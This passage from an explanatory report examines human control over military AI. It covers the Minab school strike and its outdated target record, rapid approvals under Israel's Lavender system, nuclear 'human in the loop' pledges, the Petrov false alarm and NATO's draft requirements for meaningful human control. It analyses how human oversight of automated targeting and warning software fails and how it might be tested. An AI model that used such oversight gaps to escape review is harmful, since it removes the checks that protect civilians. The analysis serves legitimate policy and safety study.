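These checks weren't independent. If a lawyer and a commander both read the same wrong record, their reviews amount to one check. The note from 2019 was independent evidence, but it was in the wrong system. The Los Angeles Times found that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and in 2020 congressional auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

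Old images are only part of the explanation. The New York Times reported that the images were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. By then the wall had been standing for at least three years, so even the old images probably showed a building cut off from the base. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers who didn't compare images from different dates would have had little reason to doubt the record. Software that makes such comparisons could have helped, but it normally ran only after a person had noticed something odd.

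A human-in-the-loop design could reverse that order. Software would compare every listed building with recent images and public maps, then send the mismatches to people. In a hypothetical list of 1,000 targets, spending half an hour on each would take 500 hours. If the software flagged 50, reviewing only those would take 25 hours. Staff might then approve the other 950 without checking them, so someone would also have to review a random sample of those. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that they hope for automated checks like these, including comparisons with services such as Google Maps.

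### The investigations

On 11 March the press reported that the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry had found that the United States was responsible for the strike and that it was a targeting mistake based on outdated data. President Trump had at first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawk missiles. The Pentagon then passed the inquiry to an unnamed general from outside Central Command.

The full findings have been slow to appear. According to members of Congress cited by KEYT, the general submitted a first version of the report in April, and Central Command had held it since. This weakened the review's independence, because the command that chose the target controlled the report about the mistake. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports that Central Command's chief told lawmakers on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end".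 Lawmakers were still demanding the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By then, an American official had told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck.

The most recent account of the findings is from September, when Bloomberg described an unreleased internal Pentagon review. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), officials involved in the review said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI had all contributed. The article's headline mentions only AI. A French article on the same report, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, identifies the AI system as Maven. The Pentagon does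 not appear to have published the review since, so it's impossible to tell how much weight the investigators gave each cause or what they meant by too much reliance on AI.

Courts have not filled the gap. In December, relatives of Iranians killed in the war asked a federal court to declare it unconstitutional. Common Dreams' *In ‘Pioneering’ Case, Iran War Victims Ask Court to Declare Trump Assault* (2026) describes a case about whether the president needed Congress's approval, not about how Central Command picks targets.

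### Were people or the software to blame?

Most officials who spoke to reporters in March blamed people for the error. They told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused it and that it looked like a common human mistake in wartime. The Washington Post (2026), which spoke to more than a dozen people in the United States and Israel, reached a similar view. Albergotti's sources argued that AI might have prevented the strike, because analysts had missed changes in the images and a school that a simple internet search would have found.

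They seem to be right about the origin of the error. The school was a fixed site next to a known base, and it probably came from a target list that the military had compiled over decades, so an AI system need not have generated it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting was a neglected career that had declined during twenty years of counterterrorism, and that he could hardly fill targeting jobs in 2017.

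The opposing argument concerns why nobody caught the error. Investigators reportedly found that, after cuts to the office responsible for protecting civilians, staff relied on AI for work that used to take human analysts hours. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report that American forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days, and that the bodies meant to oversee human review of lethal decisions were underfunded. At a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

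The pace of the strikes explains less in this case than it might seem to. The school's record had been wrong for about ten years, and the usual final review took place a day or two before a strike. By the formula used earlier, even ten reviewers on duty around the clock could have spent between 14 and 29 minutes on each of 1,000 targets in that window, and finding the school's website would have taken less time than that. However, the number of people who did this work is not public, and a much smaller staff would have had less time for each target.

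The staffing cuts may matter more. To a targeting officer looking for military objects, a wall between a base and one of its former buildings is a minor detail, whereas a specialist in civilian harm looks for schools. Human Rights Watch's *Iran*, a statement from March 2026, notes that American forces had improved their procedures in recent years by using several sources of intelligence for each target and teams that advised on the civilian surroundings. Cutting such a team removes the people most likely to ask whether a building is now in civilian use. This is true with or without AI, but faster software makes the loss harder to notice because the target list is still finished on time.

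Just Security suggests that Maven may have "laundered" a human error. If it took in the old DIA record without checking it, the software could have made an old guess look like a fresh analysis. This remains a hypothesis. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target. It would be at least as useful to know whether Maven's screen showed the record's date.

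There is some evidence that Maven, or another system, did show a warning. Dnevni avaz's *Žurba, zastarjeli sistemi i srezan tim za zaštitu civila* (2026), an article in a Bosnian newspaper, reported in July that senior American commanders had knowingly ignored database warnings about outdated intelligence when they approved the strikes. The Pentagon declined to comment because the investigation was still open. If the report is accurate, the commanders had more reason to doubt the target than the March accounts implied. But a warning that a record is old does not identify the building as a school. In a database with many outdated entries, the same warning may have appeared beside hundreds of targets, and staff would soon have stopped reading it. A system that shows the warning for every old record and still allows the strike does very little to help a commander distinguish a school from a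 disused warehouse.

TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes how Palantir has begun to promote civilian protection as a use for its products. The company has a commercial interest in arguing that better software is the answer. It may still be right about this type of error, since computers are good at comparing thousands of records with current maps, but better software would not stop a commander from pressing for the list to be finished sooner.

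### What the law expected of the reviewers

Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International both consider the strike a violation of the laws of war. Just Security's more detailed analysis separates the duty to attack only military objects from the duty to verify that a target is one. American doctrine excuses a reasonable, good-faith mistake under the first duty. Under the second, it is hard to defend using data several years old for a fixed building that anyone could see in commercial satellite images, especially when the attacker chooses the date of the strike.

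A war crime is much harder to prove, since it generally requires intent, and nobody in the chain appears to have known that the building was a school. According to Just Security, a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law is more realistic, because a prosecutor would only have to show that a particular person neglected a duty they knew or should have known about. That person may be difficult to find, because the record passed through the DIA, Central Command's targeting officers, lawyers and a commander, and each of them could say that someone else was supposed to have checked it.

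### What the people approving the strikes could have done

In both wars a person approved the software's targets before a strike, but the approval was a weak check, for different reasons. The Israeli officers could, at least in principle, have looked at the raw intelligence in a target's file, which might have shown that a marked man was a civil defence worker. By their account, nobody required them to look, and their pace of work made it impractical. The Americans could have found the school with an internet search or a recent satellite picture. The note that would have alerted them was in a system they didn't use.

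The two cases also differed in how much time was available. Twenty seconds is too short to investigate anyone. For Minab, the military had years to correct the record and at least a day for a last review, so the decision was slow for military command and control. The available accounts don't include how many minutes anyone spent on the school itself.

It is harder to say whether officers could refuse a target. An Israeli officer could reject a woman's name but would have needed a reason to reject a man's, and the procedure left no time to find one. Superiors wanted more targets, and no source described a reward for removing one. American commanders had full authority to take a building off the list, and former officials told Albergotti that commanders would have done so if anyone had identified the building as a school. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that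 it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, which suggests that asking for more checks would not have seemed strange or disloyal.

The two procedures therefore need different changes. Requiring reviewers to spend ten minutes on each person and open the underlying intelligence would have changed how the army used Lavender and added some weeks to its work. The same rule might not have protected the school in Minab if reviewers had spent that time reading the DIA's record. They needed a second source not derived from that record, and a requirement to check it before the target went to a commander.

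## Nuclear weapons: a promise to keep a human in the loop

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Israel and North Korea do not appear to have. Governments are usually more careful about such promises, and the US weapons directive avoids the phrase "in the loop". The nuclear promise is clearest about the final order and much less clear about the rest of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of an attack and carry orders to use nuclear weapons or hold back.

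### Who has promised what

The wording below comes from the Arms Control Association's July 2026 fact sheet, *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

| Who | When | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, whatever the use of AI |
| US, Britain, France | August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
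| US, Nuclear Posture Review | October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| US and China (Biden and Xi) | November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| US Congress, defence act for 2025 | December 2024 | AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions |
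| China, white paper | November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" |
| India | February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
| US, report to a treaty conference | May 2026 | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" |
| Russia, report to the same conference | 2026 | Human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (unofficial translation) |

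Pakistan supports the principle and has urged every nuclear-armed state to endorse it. It also joined the United States, Britain and France in endorsing the Blueprint for Action, a document from a 2024 summit on military AI that repeats the wording those three allies used in August 2022. The other five nuclear-armed states did not endorse the document.

"Informing" is the most important word in the allied wording because it extends the promise from the leader's order to the people who tell the leader what is happening. The sentence agreed by Biden and Xi covers only the decision, and the American statute covers only its execution. The statute would therefore allow software to detect an attack, assess it and recommend a response.

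The American wording has also changed. The 2022 version required a human for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions, and the May 2026 version leaves those four words out. The Arms Control Association treats the new sentence as a reaffirmation, which is probably what the administration intended. Read strictly, though, the old sentence requires a person at every critical action, while the new one might require only one person somewhere in the process. The United States will not replace the 2022 review soon, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*.

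China's latest wording is looser than its agreement with Biden. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, notes that the 2025 white paper referred again to "relevant" weapons without explicitly naming nuclear ones. Russia's wording is also loose, since a human can have a decisive role without having the only one. The commander of Russia's strategic missile forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision was "currently impractical", according to Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*. He was judging the technology of the time and could revise that view.

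No government in the table has promised to keep AI out of early warning. The three allies promised procedures that give leaders "sufficient time" in a crisis, as Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) note in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, but the allies did not specify how many minutes that means. Governments also have not agreed on which actions count as critical.

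On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly went further and demanded human control and oversight of NC3 systems as a whole, in its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines that put this into practice. The United Nations reports 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France all voted against, although the resolution cites the British and French promise. One possible reason is that control over whole systems would reach further into warning and communications than control over decisions does. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes an American explanation, but it concerns a companion resolution on military AI in general, which the US delegation feared would lead to "a global governance regime".

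Other forums have not produced a common text either. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for which the American and Russian reports were written, ended without consensus (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*, 2026). On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control of all such weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted that meeting (95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 2026).

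### From detection to decision

Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to fly between continents, and the country under attack wants to launch its own missiles before the incoming warheads destroy them in their silos. The real procedures are secret and differ between countries, but the steps would be roughly as follows, with illustrative timings.

| Minutes after launch | Step | What people do | What AI could do |
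|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Detection | Operators see that a satellite has picked up hot exhaust | Distinguish missiles from other sources of heat and light |
| 1–6 | Assessment | Warning officers look for faults and estimate the size of the attack | Combine satellite, radar and intelligence data in one picture |
| 6–11 | Briefing | Commanders explain the attack and the possible responses | Draft and rank the responses |
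| 11–23 | Decision | The leader orders a response or waits | Nothing, if the promises hold |
| 23–30 | Execution | Crews verify the order and launch | Route messages around damaged links |

In this example the leader has 12 minutes. By some estimates, an American president would have only two or three. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 15 minutes or less, but the four other steps take 18 minutes, so the staff would have to shorten the checking or the briefing.

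Neighbouring nuclear powers have even less time. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Pakistan had barely enough time to get a leader on the telephone. An adviser to its prime minister later said it had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether an incoming BrahMos carried a nuclear warhead, according to Su, Wan and colleagues.

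Part of this time pressure is a choice. A leader has to decide within minutes only if the country wants the option of firing before the enemy's warheads land, a policy called launch on warning. A country whose missile submarines can survive an attack could wait to see whether anything explodes. Su and colleagues nevertheless find that states with launch-on-warning policies seem to be holding to them more firmly, and US officials think China may be adopting one.

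### What the promise leaves to software

If faster software cut detection, assessment and briefing from 11 minutes to 5, the leader in the example would have 18 minutes instead of 12. *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) describes how Cold War forces already used rule-based programs for missile guidance and the logistics of launch orders, and partly automated their early warning. Newer AI models can handle far more kinds of data, but their conclusions are harder for people to explain.

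Warning software also has an unusual training problem, because there have been very few nuclear crises and no missile attack of the kind it is supposed to recognise. Developers can simulate attacks, but then the model learns their assumptions about how an enemy would attack. A more capable model would still have no real attacks to learn from.

A less obvious risk is that AI could make separate warnings depend on each other. The US government says its policy is to launch only when several independent sensors indicate an attack. Suppose a satellite network and a radar network each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will give one on the same day about once in 2,700 years. Now suppose one program interprets the data from both, and in a tenth of the satellite false alarms the same fault also produces a false radar track. The double false alarm then happens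 about once in 27 years. A human leader would still make the final decision, but would see two confirmations that came from the same fault, much as the reviewers of the Minab target could check each other's work against the same outdated record.

### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow, where the Soviet Union received data from Oko, its new early-warning satellite system. The system reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, and then four more. Tensions were already high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm, although he later said he had been only about 50 percent sure.

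In interviews years later, Petrov gave several reasons. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, because five would do limited damage and provoke a devastating response. He thought the satellite system was immature. The ground radars also showed nothing, though they could not detect missiles until they rose above the horizon. No missiles arrived, and investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

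The computer gave Petrov the number of missiles, but only someone with a view of American strategy would have found that number suspicious. As an engineer who had worked on the system, he also knew its weaknesses. Petrov believed that some of his colleagues, whose training was more purely military, would have reported an attack.

This background knowledge matters a great deal, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the system gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000 and never misses a real attack. On an ordinary day, when the chance of an attack is one in a million, an alarm is about 99% likely to be false. If the daily chance of an attack rises to one in 1,000 during a severe crisis, the same alarm is about 91% likely to be real.

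The number of missiles also affects the chance that the crisis alarm is real. Suppose half of all false alarms show only a handful of missiles, but only one real attack in 100 would be that small. If the crisis alarm shows a handful, the chance that it is real drops from 91% to 17%. If one real attack in four would be that small, the chance drops only to 83%. An officer who reasons as Petrov did therefore needs to be right about how likely the enemy would be to start a war with only a few missiles.

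The Arms Control Association (2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to revise its guidance on nuclear use to emphasise tactical weapons and limited options. A limited option might not involve missiles from American silos, but a Russian officer who saw a warning of five missiles today would have somewhat less reason to dismiss it.

Petrov also worked at the assessment step and had no authority to launch anything. If software had done his job and passed the warning on as genuine, the Soviet leader would still have made the final decision, with a few minutes left and little reason to doubt what he heard. This arrangement would have satisfied the sentence Biden and Xi agreed on. The 2022 allied wording might have required a human in Petrov's role, but only if assessing a warning counts as a critical action.

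### Does the promise guarantee anything?

Notes on the website Russia Matters, published with a summary of Saltini's *AI and Nuclear Command, Control and Communications* (2023), argue that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". An operator does not help if they cannot work out that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. On this view, the design of the command network and the assumptions behind it matter more than the AI's sophistication.

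This is largely right about false warnings. A leader whose advisers all say that missiles are coming has no independent way to find out that they aren't. But the promise also rules out automatic launch, in which a fault could start a nuclear war with nobody able to refuse. Even a leader who believed nine out of ten false warnings would prevent one war that an automatic system would have started.

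Automatic launch also has some strategic appeal, so giving it up is a real concession. An enemy may doubt that a leader would order retaliation after the country had already been destroyed, but an automatic system would not depend on that order. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Automatic launch appeals most to a government that fears a first strike would kill its leaders. The Soviet Union feared this in the 1980s and built the Perimeter system to ensure retaliation, although by most accounts it left the last step to officers in a bunker.

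A rival cannot easily check whether a government is keeping the promise, because adding AI to a weapon system may not change anything visible from outside. The promise can still matter at home, where an officer or engineer can cite it against a proposal to automate the launch.

Some officials from countries without nuclear weapons object for a different reason. They worry that insisting on human control makes a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Su and colleagues report that such doubts led the United States to drop the sentence about nuclear weapons from its 2023 declaration on military AI. The promise does nothing to stop a leader who wants to start a nuclear war.

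### Going beyond the phrase

The most developed proposals for improving on the promise come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In their March 2025 paper, Su and colleagues argue that "human in the loop" is too narrow because it deals mainly with the decision to use nuclear weapons, and so with accidental use. They suspect nuclear powers find it acceptable partly because it is so narrow and requires no fundamental change to their weapons or strategies.

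The proposal has two levels. All nine nuclear-armed states would adopt a general promise to keep a human in the loop. They would also identify the systems in which advanced AI worries them most and agree on technical limits for those systems. They could update these limits as the technology changed without renegotiating the promise.

SIPRI's October 2025 report suggests more specific measures, including an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapons. The ban might have to cover any autonomous platform that can carry either nuclear or conventional arms, because a state could otherwise just call its system conventional. The report also suggests hotlines for incidents involving AI, shutdown mechanisms, and rules of behaviour modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. The ban is probably the easiest of these to agree on, but it would also change the least, because nobody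 is thought to operate such a weapon yet.

Saalman, writing for SIPRI in February 2026, surveys AI functions such as missile guidance, situational awareness and simulation in Chinese, Indian and American systems. She argues for starting with these functions because they are easier to compare than official statements. Her evidence comes partly from media and industry reports, which may exaggerate how much AI a weapon contains. Still, governments might be able to agree on a rule for software that classifies missile launches even if they cannot agree on a definition of human control.

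SIPRI mostly leaves governments to decide what the technical limits should be. One possible limit, meant to guard against shared errors, is that no single program should interpret both satellite and radar data before a warning officer has seen each separately. A government could adopt this rule without a treaty and without showing its software to anyone. The tests suggested earlier for targeting staff, which plant known errors, would also work for warning crews. Some of the false alarms should show several hundred missiles, so that crews cannot rely on Petrov's reasoning that a real attack would be larger.

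## NATO's study of meaningful human control: from principle to engineering requirement

Engineers cannot build "meaningful human control" into a system until someone turns the phrase into testable requirements. Researchers from seven countries spent about four years on that problem. Their report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, is dated December 2025, and NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) released it on 14 January 2026.

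The research group, HFM-330, worked under NATO's panel on human factors and medicine. Its members were researchers from organizations such as the US Air Force's research laboratory, NASA, the Dutch institute TNO, Germany's Fraunhofer institutes and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). They were not policymakers, so no armed force has to follow their advice.

NATO's report presents 17 ways to support human control, ranging from technical design practices to measures of situational awareness and training for organisations, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI* adds that the group found no universal solution, and that people who agree on the need for control still disagree about what it involves.

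The group treats control as a property of people, machines and organisations together, so a contractor can't add it as a component. The report illustrates this with a "bowtie" model that connects an operator and a machine with organisations, society and even the Earth and space. *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) had already described the model. It is a useful reminder that a staffing cut far from the battlefield can weaken control, but it is too broad to test a targeting system against.

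### What counts as control

The group's definition and draft requirements are easier to test. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, takes them from a 2024 draft of the report. Both authors work at Dstl, and Boardman belonged to the group. Under the working definition, people have control if they can make informed choices early enough to influence the system, either to bring about an effect they want or to prevent one they don't.

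The group divides control into six dimensions, which are close to the four conditions for a real decision (time, information, understanding and authority). It keeps time as it is and defines information as an accurate understanding of the situation. It splits understanding of the system into knowing its present state and predicting what it will do. It splits authority into freedom to choose among all the available courses of action and having controls that change the system's behaviour.

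Being able to predict a system's behavior matters most when nobody will be monitoring it. A commander who sends a drone to hunt for radars for two hours has to judge beforehand how it will behave if, for example, a civilian convoy drives through the area.

Boardman and McNeish stress that each dimension is a matter of degree, which is realistic but makes an overall score misleading. A commander who has an hour to decide, full authority and no access to the satellite images would have a high average score across the six dimensions and still be unable to spot a school. For a single decision, the weakest dimension probably matters more than the average.

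### The philosophical account

Much of this work draws on *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), which argues that being in the loop is not enough for control, because a person may be able to influence one part of a process but not the part that matters most morally. The person may also lack information or options, or be psychologically unable to respond properly in the circumstances.

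Their theory comes from the debate about free will, where the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza asked how people can be responsible for actions that have causes. Their answer, roughly, was that people control an action if it comes from their own decision-making and that decision-making responds to reasons. A driver who would brake if a child ran into the road is in control of the car in this sense, even on a day when no child appears. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from one person's mind to a whole system of people and machines, and set two conditions:

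- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** it must be possible to trace the outcome to at least one person, in design or in use, who properly understands the system and their own moral responsibility for what it does.

Tracking can be tested on any strike by asking whether the system would have behaved differently if the morally relevant facts had been different. In Minab, part of a naval base became a school, but the American target record stayed the same for about ten years. The system of databases, software, lawyers and commanders failed to track the most important fact about the building. Tracing is also doubtful, because each person who handled the record seems to have relied on someone else to check it.

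Lavender gives a different result. If the Israeli officers' account is right, the army approved the system knowing that about one in ten of the people it marked had been marked by mistake. That decision is fairly easy to trace to whoever made it. But for a civil defence worker on the list, the system still failed to track the fact that he was not a militant. Tracing a strike to the person responsible doesn't establish whether the strike was right.

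Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. The Goalkeeper, a naval gun that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, might satisfy both. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) note in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* that crews use its autonomous mode only in open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. An analyst who approves a name after 20 seconds is in the loop, but that approval might satisfy neither condition.

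The theory gives less guidance on whose reasons should count. *Many roads lead to Rome*, a study of doctors' attitudes to decision software, points out that anyone applying the tracking condition must first settle which norms and values the system should follow. A targeting system could respond perfectly to the wishes of a commander who accepts 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The law of war rules out some such wishes but leaves commanders a lot of discretion.

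The theory is also still too general to use as an engineering requirement. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) considers meaningful human control more a "control philosophy" than a specific, actionable theory. *Meaningful human control* (2021) similarly treats tracking and tracing as high-level requirements that still need to be broken down into more concrete properties.

### Draft requirements with blanks

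HFM-330 tried to be more concrete by drafting example requirements for each of its six dimensions. One is that a system shall provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation and the system's state, predict its behaviour, decide and act. Another is that a trained person must be able to constrain the system's effects, for example by time, area or permitted actions.

The square brackets mark blanks that each project has to replace with measurable values. The project also has to write a test for each, probably with real users in a live or simulated setting. Boardman and McNeish define a requirement as a statement that is, among other things, "unambiguous, testable or measurable". By that definition, the drafts are templates for requirements.

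The values have to vary with the situation, but most disagreement about human control is over what they should be. A project could write "two seconds" in the brackets, build a system that gives reviewers two seconds, and pass its own test.

An experiment could supply a better number. Suppose, to use invented figures, that reviewers catch 20% of planted errors when they have 30 seconds per target, 50% with two minutes, 80% with ten and 83% with twenty. Ten minutes would then be a defensible minimum, since reviewers given twenty could check only half as many targets and would catch only another 3% of the errors.

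### Testing control with soldiers

Van Diggelen and colleagues propose three measures for laboratory tests. "Experienced" control is whether people feel in control, which researchers can assess with questionnaires and interviews. "Moral ability" is whether people had the expertise, time and awareness of the situation to make the right decisions. In a "values evaluation", people say afterwards whether they found the team's decisions ethically acceptable.

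The researchers tried part of this with eight soldiers, who walked on a treadmill through a virtual town. An explosion had hit a block of flats, and small teams of soldiers and unarmed, dog-shaped robots had to search for victims or gather intelligence on possible attackers. Several soldiers said control was important but should not mean approving many of the robots' actions. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. In response, the researchers added a requirement to limit the communication load.

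A trial with eight people and an unarmed robot can't show how a targeting staff would behave, although it did produce a new requirement before anyone had built the system. A bigger limitation is that none of the three measures directly counts how many bad recommendations people catch. The Vincennes crew, for example, might have reported feeling well informed. Research on cars has begun to deal with this problem. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares drivers' sense of control over partly automated cars with measurements of what they do.

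*White paper* (2026), which covers moving civilian research into defence, describes meaningful human control as a legal and engineering requirement but "not yet a validated interface". It puts testing of override and abort mechanisms with real operators in 2029–2030, several years after the campaign in Iran.

### Requirements that could fail a test

The table below gives seven requirements for a headquarters that reviews planned strikes on fixed targets. All the pass marks are invented. The last column shows which ideas come from published work and which are illustrations.

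| Requirement | Invented pass mark | Origin of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum review time | The file is open for ten minutes before the reviewer can approve | NATO group's draft, with the number left blank |
| Maximum caseload | 36 targets per reviewer in an eight-hour shift | Illustration; the limit on communication load that van Diggelen and colleagues added is related |
| Independent evidence | One source less than 90 days old that does not derive from the target record | Illustration, based on Minab |
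| Displayed uncertainty | The screen shows the age of each source and the software's error rate on similar targets | Partly the NATO group, whose dimensions cover the origin, quality and accuracy of information |
| Recorded reason | The reviewer names the evidence that justified approval | Illustration; Annett and Giordano propose decision logs that others can audit |
| Planted errors | Reviewers catch 16 of 20 and reject no more than 5% of correct recommendations | Illustration |
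| A working way to refuse | A refusal at any point before launch halts the strike within five seconds | NATO group's dimensions; *White paper* calls for tests of override and abort |

At ten minutes each, 36 targets take six hours, which leaves two hours of the shift for breaks and difficult cases.

The 20-second reviews reported for Lavender would fail the time requirement, and the Minab strike would have failed the requirement for independent evidence. The Minab error might have gone undetected under the NATO group's drafts, because they require information that gives an accurate picture of the situation but don't require it to come from a separate source.

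Review time is the easiest requirement to measure but also the easiest to evade, since a reviewer can open the file without reading it. Planted errors directly measure whether a crew catches mistakes, provided there are enough of them. With five planted errors and a pass mark of four, a crew that catches only half of all errors would still pass about 19% of the time by luck. With twenty and a pass mark of sixteen, the same crew would pass about 0.6% of the time. The limit on rejecting correct recommendations is necessary because a crew that rejected everything would catch every error.

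Planting errors during real operations is dangerous, because a software fault could turn a false target into a real strike. Exercises are safer, but reviewers know they are being tested and may be unusually careful. A headquarters could instead mix copies of old cases, unconnected to any weapon, into a reviewer's queue. It would have to keep changing the kinds of error in them, or reviewers would learn to recognise the test cases.

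Reviewers also need to be willing to refuse under pressure, even when the refuse button works. An exercise could test this by including a bad target that a senior officer is impatient to strike and recording whether the reviewer still says no. If nobody ever refuses in such exercises, the requirement has not been met, even if the button works.

These pass marks would make no sense for a ship under missile attack. The test there would be whether the crew knew, before switching on automatic fire, which friendly and civilian aircraft were in the sector.

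Boardman and McNeish name two larger problems that need more work. Control over each system separately may not ensure control over several connected systems. One program's mistaken label can become the next program's input even if both programs passed their own tests. Control also has to be reassessed quickly during an operation, because the battlefield changes and developers may retrain the software. After a mid-campaign update, last month's detection rate could no longer apply. In its summary of the symposium that included their paper, NATO STO worried that human factors would become the "first victim of speed (again)".

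### The proposal for continuous control

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, call the standard answer, that no machine may use lethal force without human approval, "as obvious as it is wrong". By the time a person is asked for approval, the software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave that person few choices. Requiring approval for every intermediate step would restore those choices but lose the speed that makes AI attractive.

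They propose writing the commander's intentions and limits into the software, which would apply them continuously. They call the model SYNTHComm. The article, which Breaking Defense published, describes it with a formula that amounts to:

S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

Here A(f) is the system's activity, sorted by how quickly its parts change. The commander's aims and policy limits change slowly, while reactions to local events change fast. The weighting W(f), like a stereo equaliser, sets how strongly each part affects the system's resulting behaviour, S(f). With a weight of 1 on the mission's aims and 0.3 on sudden changes of target (invented numbers), a drone would mostly stick to its plan when a new contact appeared.

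The formula is not yet a design. An equaliser raises or lowers levels, whereas a ban on attacking hospitals has to reduce one kind of action to zero. The ban changes slowly, but a drone could break it in a single fast decision, so sorting activity by speed does not separate lawful actions from unlawful ones. The article also defines S(f) inconsistently, as the resulting behaviour in the text and as "supervisory constraints" in the figure caption, and it reports no experiment.

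The basic idea doesn't depend on the phrase "meaningful human control". *Meaningful human command* (2023) explored "advance control directives", which people draw up before deploying an autonomous system. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing talk of control with talk of command, partly because it seems paradoxical to pursue autonomous systems that have little capacity to meet requirements for human control.

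Rules inside the software can also, for example, require every list to include the option with the lowest expected civilian harm, which a final approval cannot do. Software can apply such a rule consistently to thousands of lists.

### Who notices when the rules do not fit?

Suppose a commander forbids strikes within 300 metres of any listed hospital. Shelling then forces one hospital to move its patients to a sports hall that is not on the list. The software classifies a truck parked outside the hall as military. It applies the commander's rule correctly, and the strike goes ahead.

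The software could detect the problem only if it had data about the move and its developers had designed it to interpret such data. The commander wrote the rule days earlier and believes it protects the patients. An operator watching the video might see stretchers, but Annett and Giordano expect direct human interaction to decrease as autonomy increases, so the person most likely to notice the problem would have the smallest part in the decision.

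Control in advance generally has this weakness. Van Diggelen and colleagues explain that people who decide beforehand have more time to think but less accurate information about the situation than people who decide on the spot. They recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and leaving room for last-minute changes. The Patriot's software, with rules inherited from Safeguard, showed the weakness of deciding in advance when it classified a British Tornado as a missile.

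A person who gives final approval for the strike might do no better if the screen shows only a truck and its distance from the nearest listed hospital. Both arrangements need evidence from outside the software and someone whose job is to look at it.

Rules can also expire. The hospital rule could lapse after 24 hours unless the commander renews it with a fresh list. Testers could plant situations in which following a rule gives the wrong result, then time how long it takes anyone to notice. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe another option, in which the software recognises that a situation is morally sensitive and passes it to a person. That would work best for the kinds of situation designers had foreseen, so the software might miss the sports hall.

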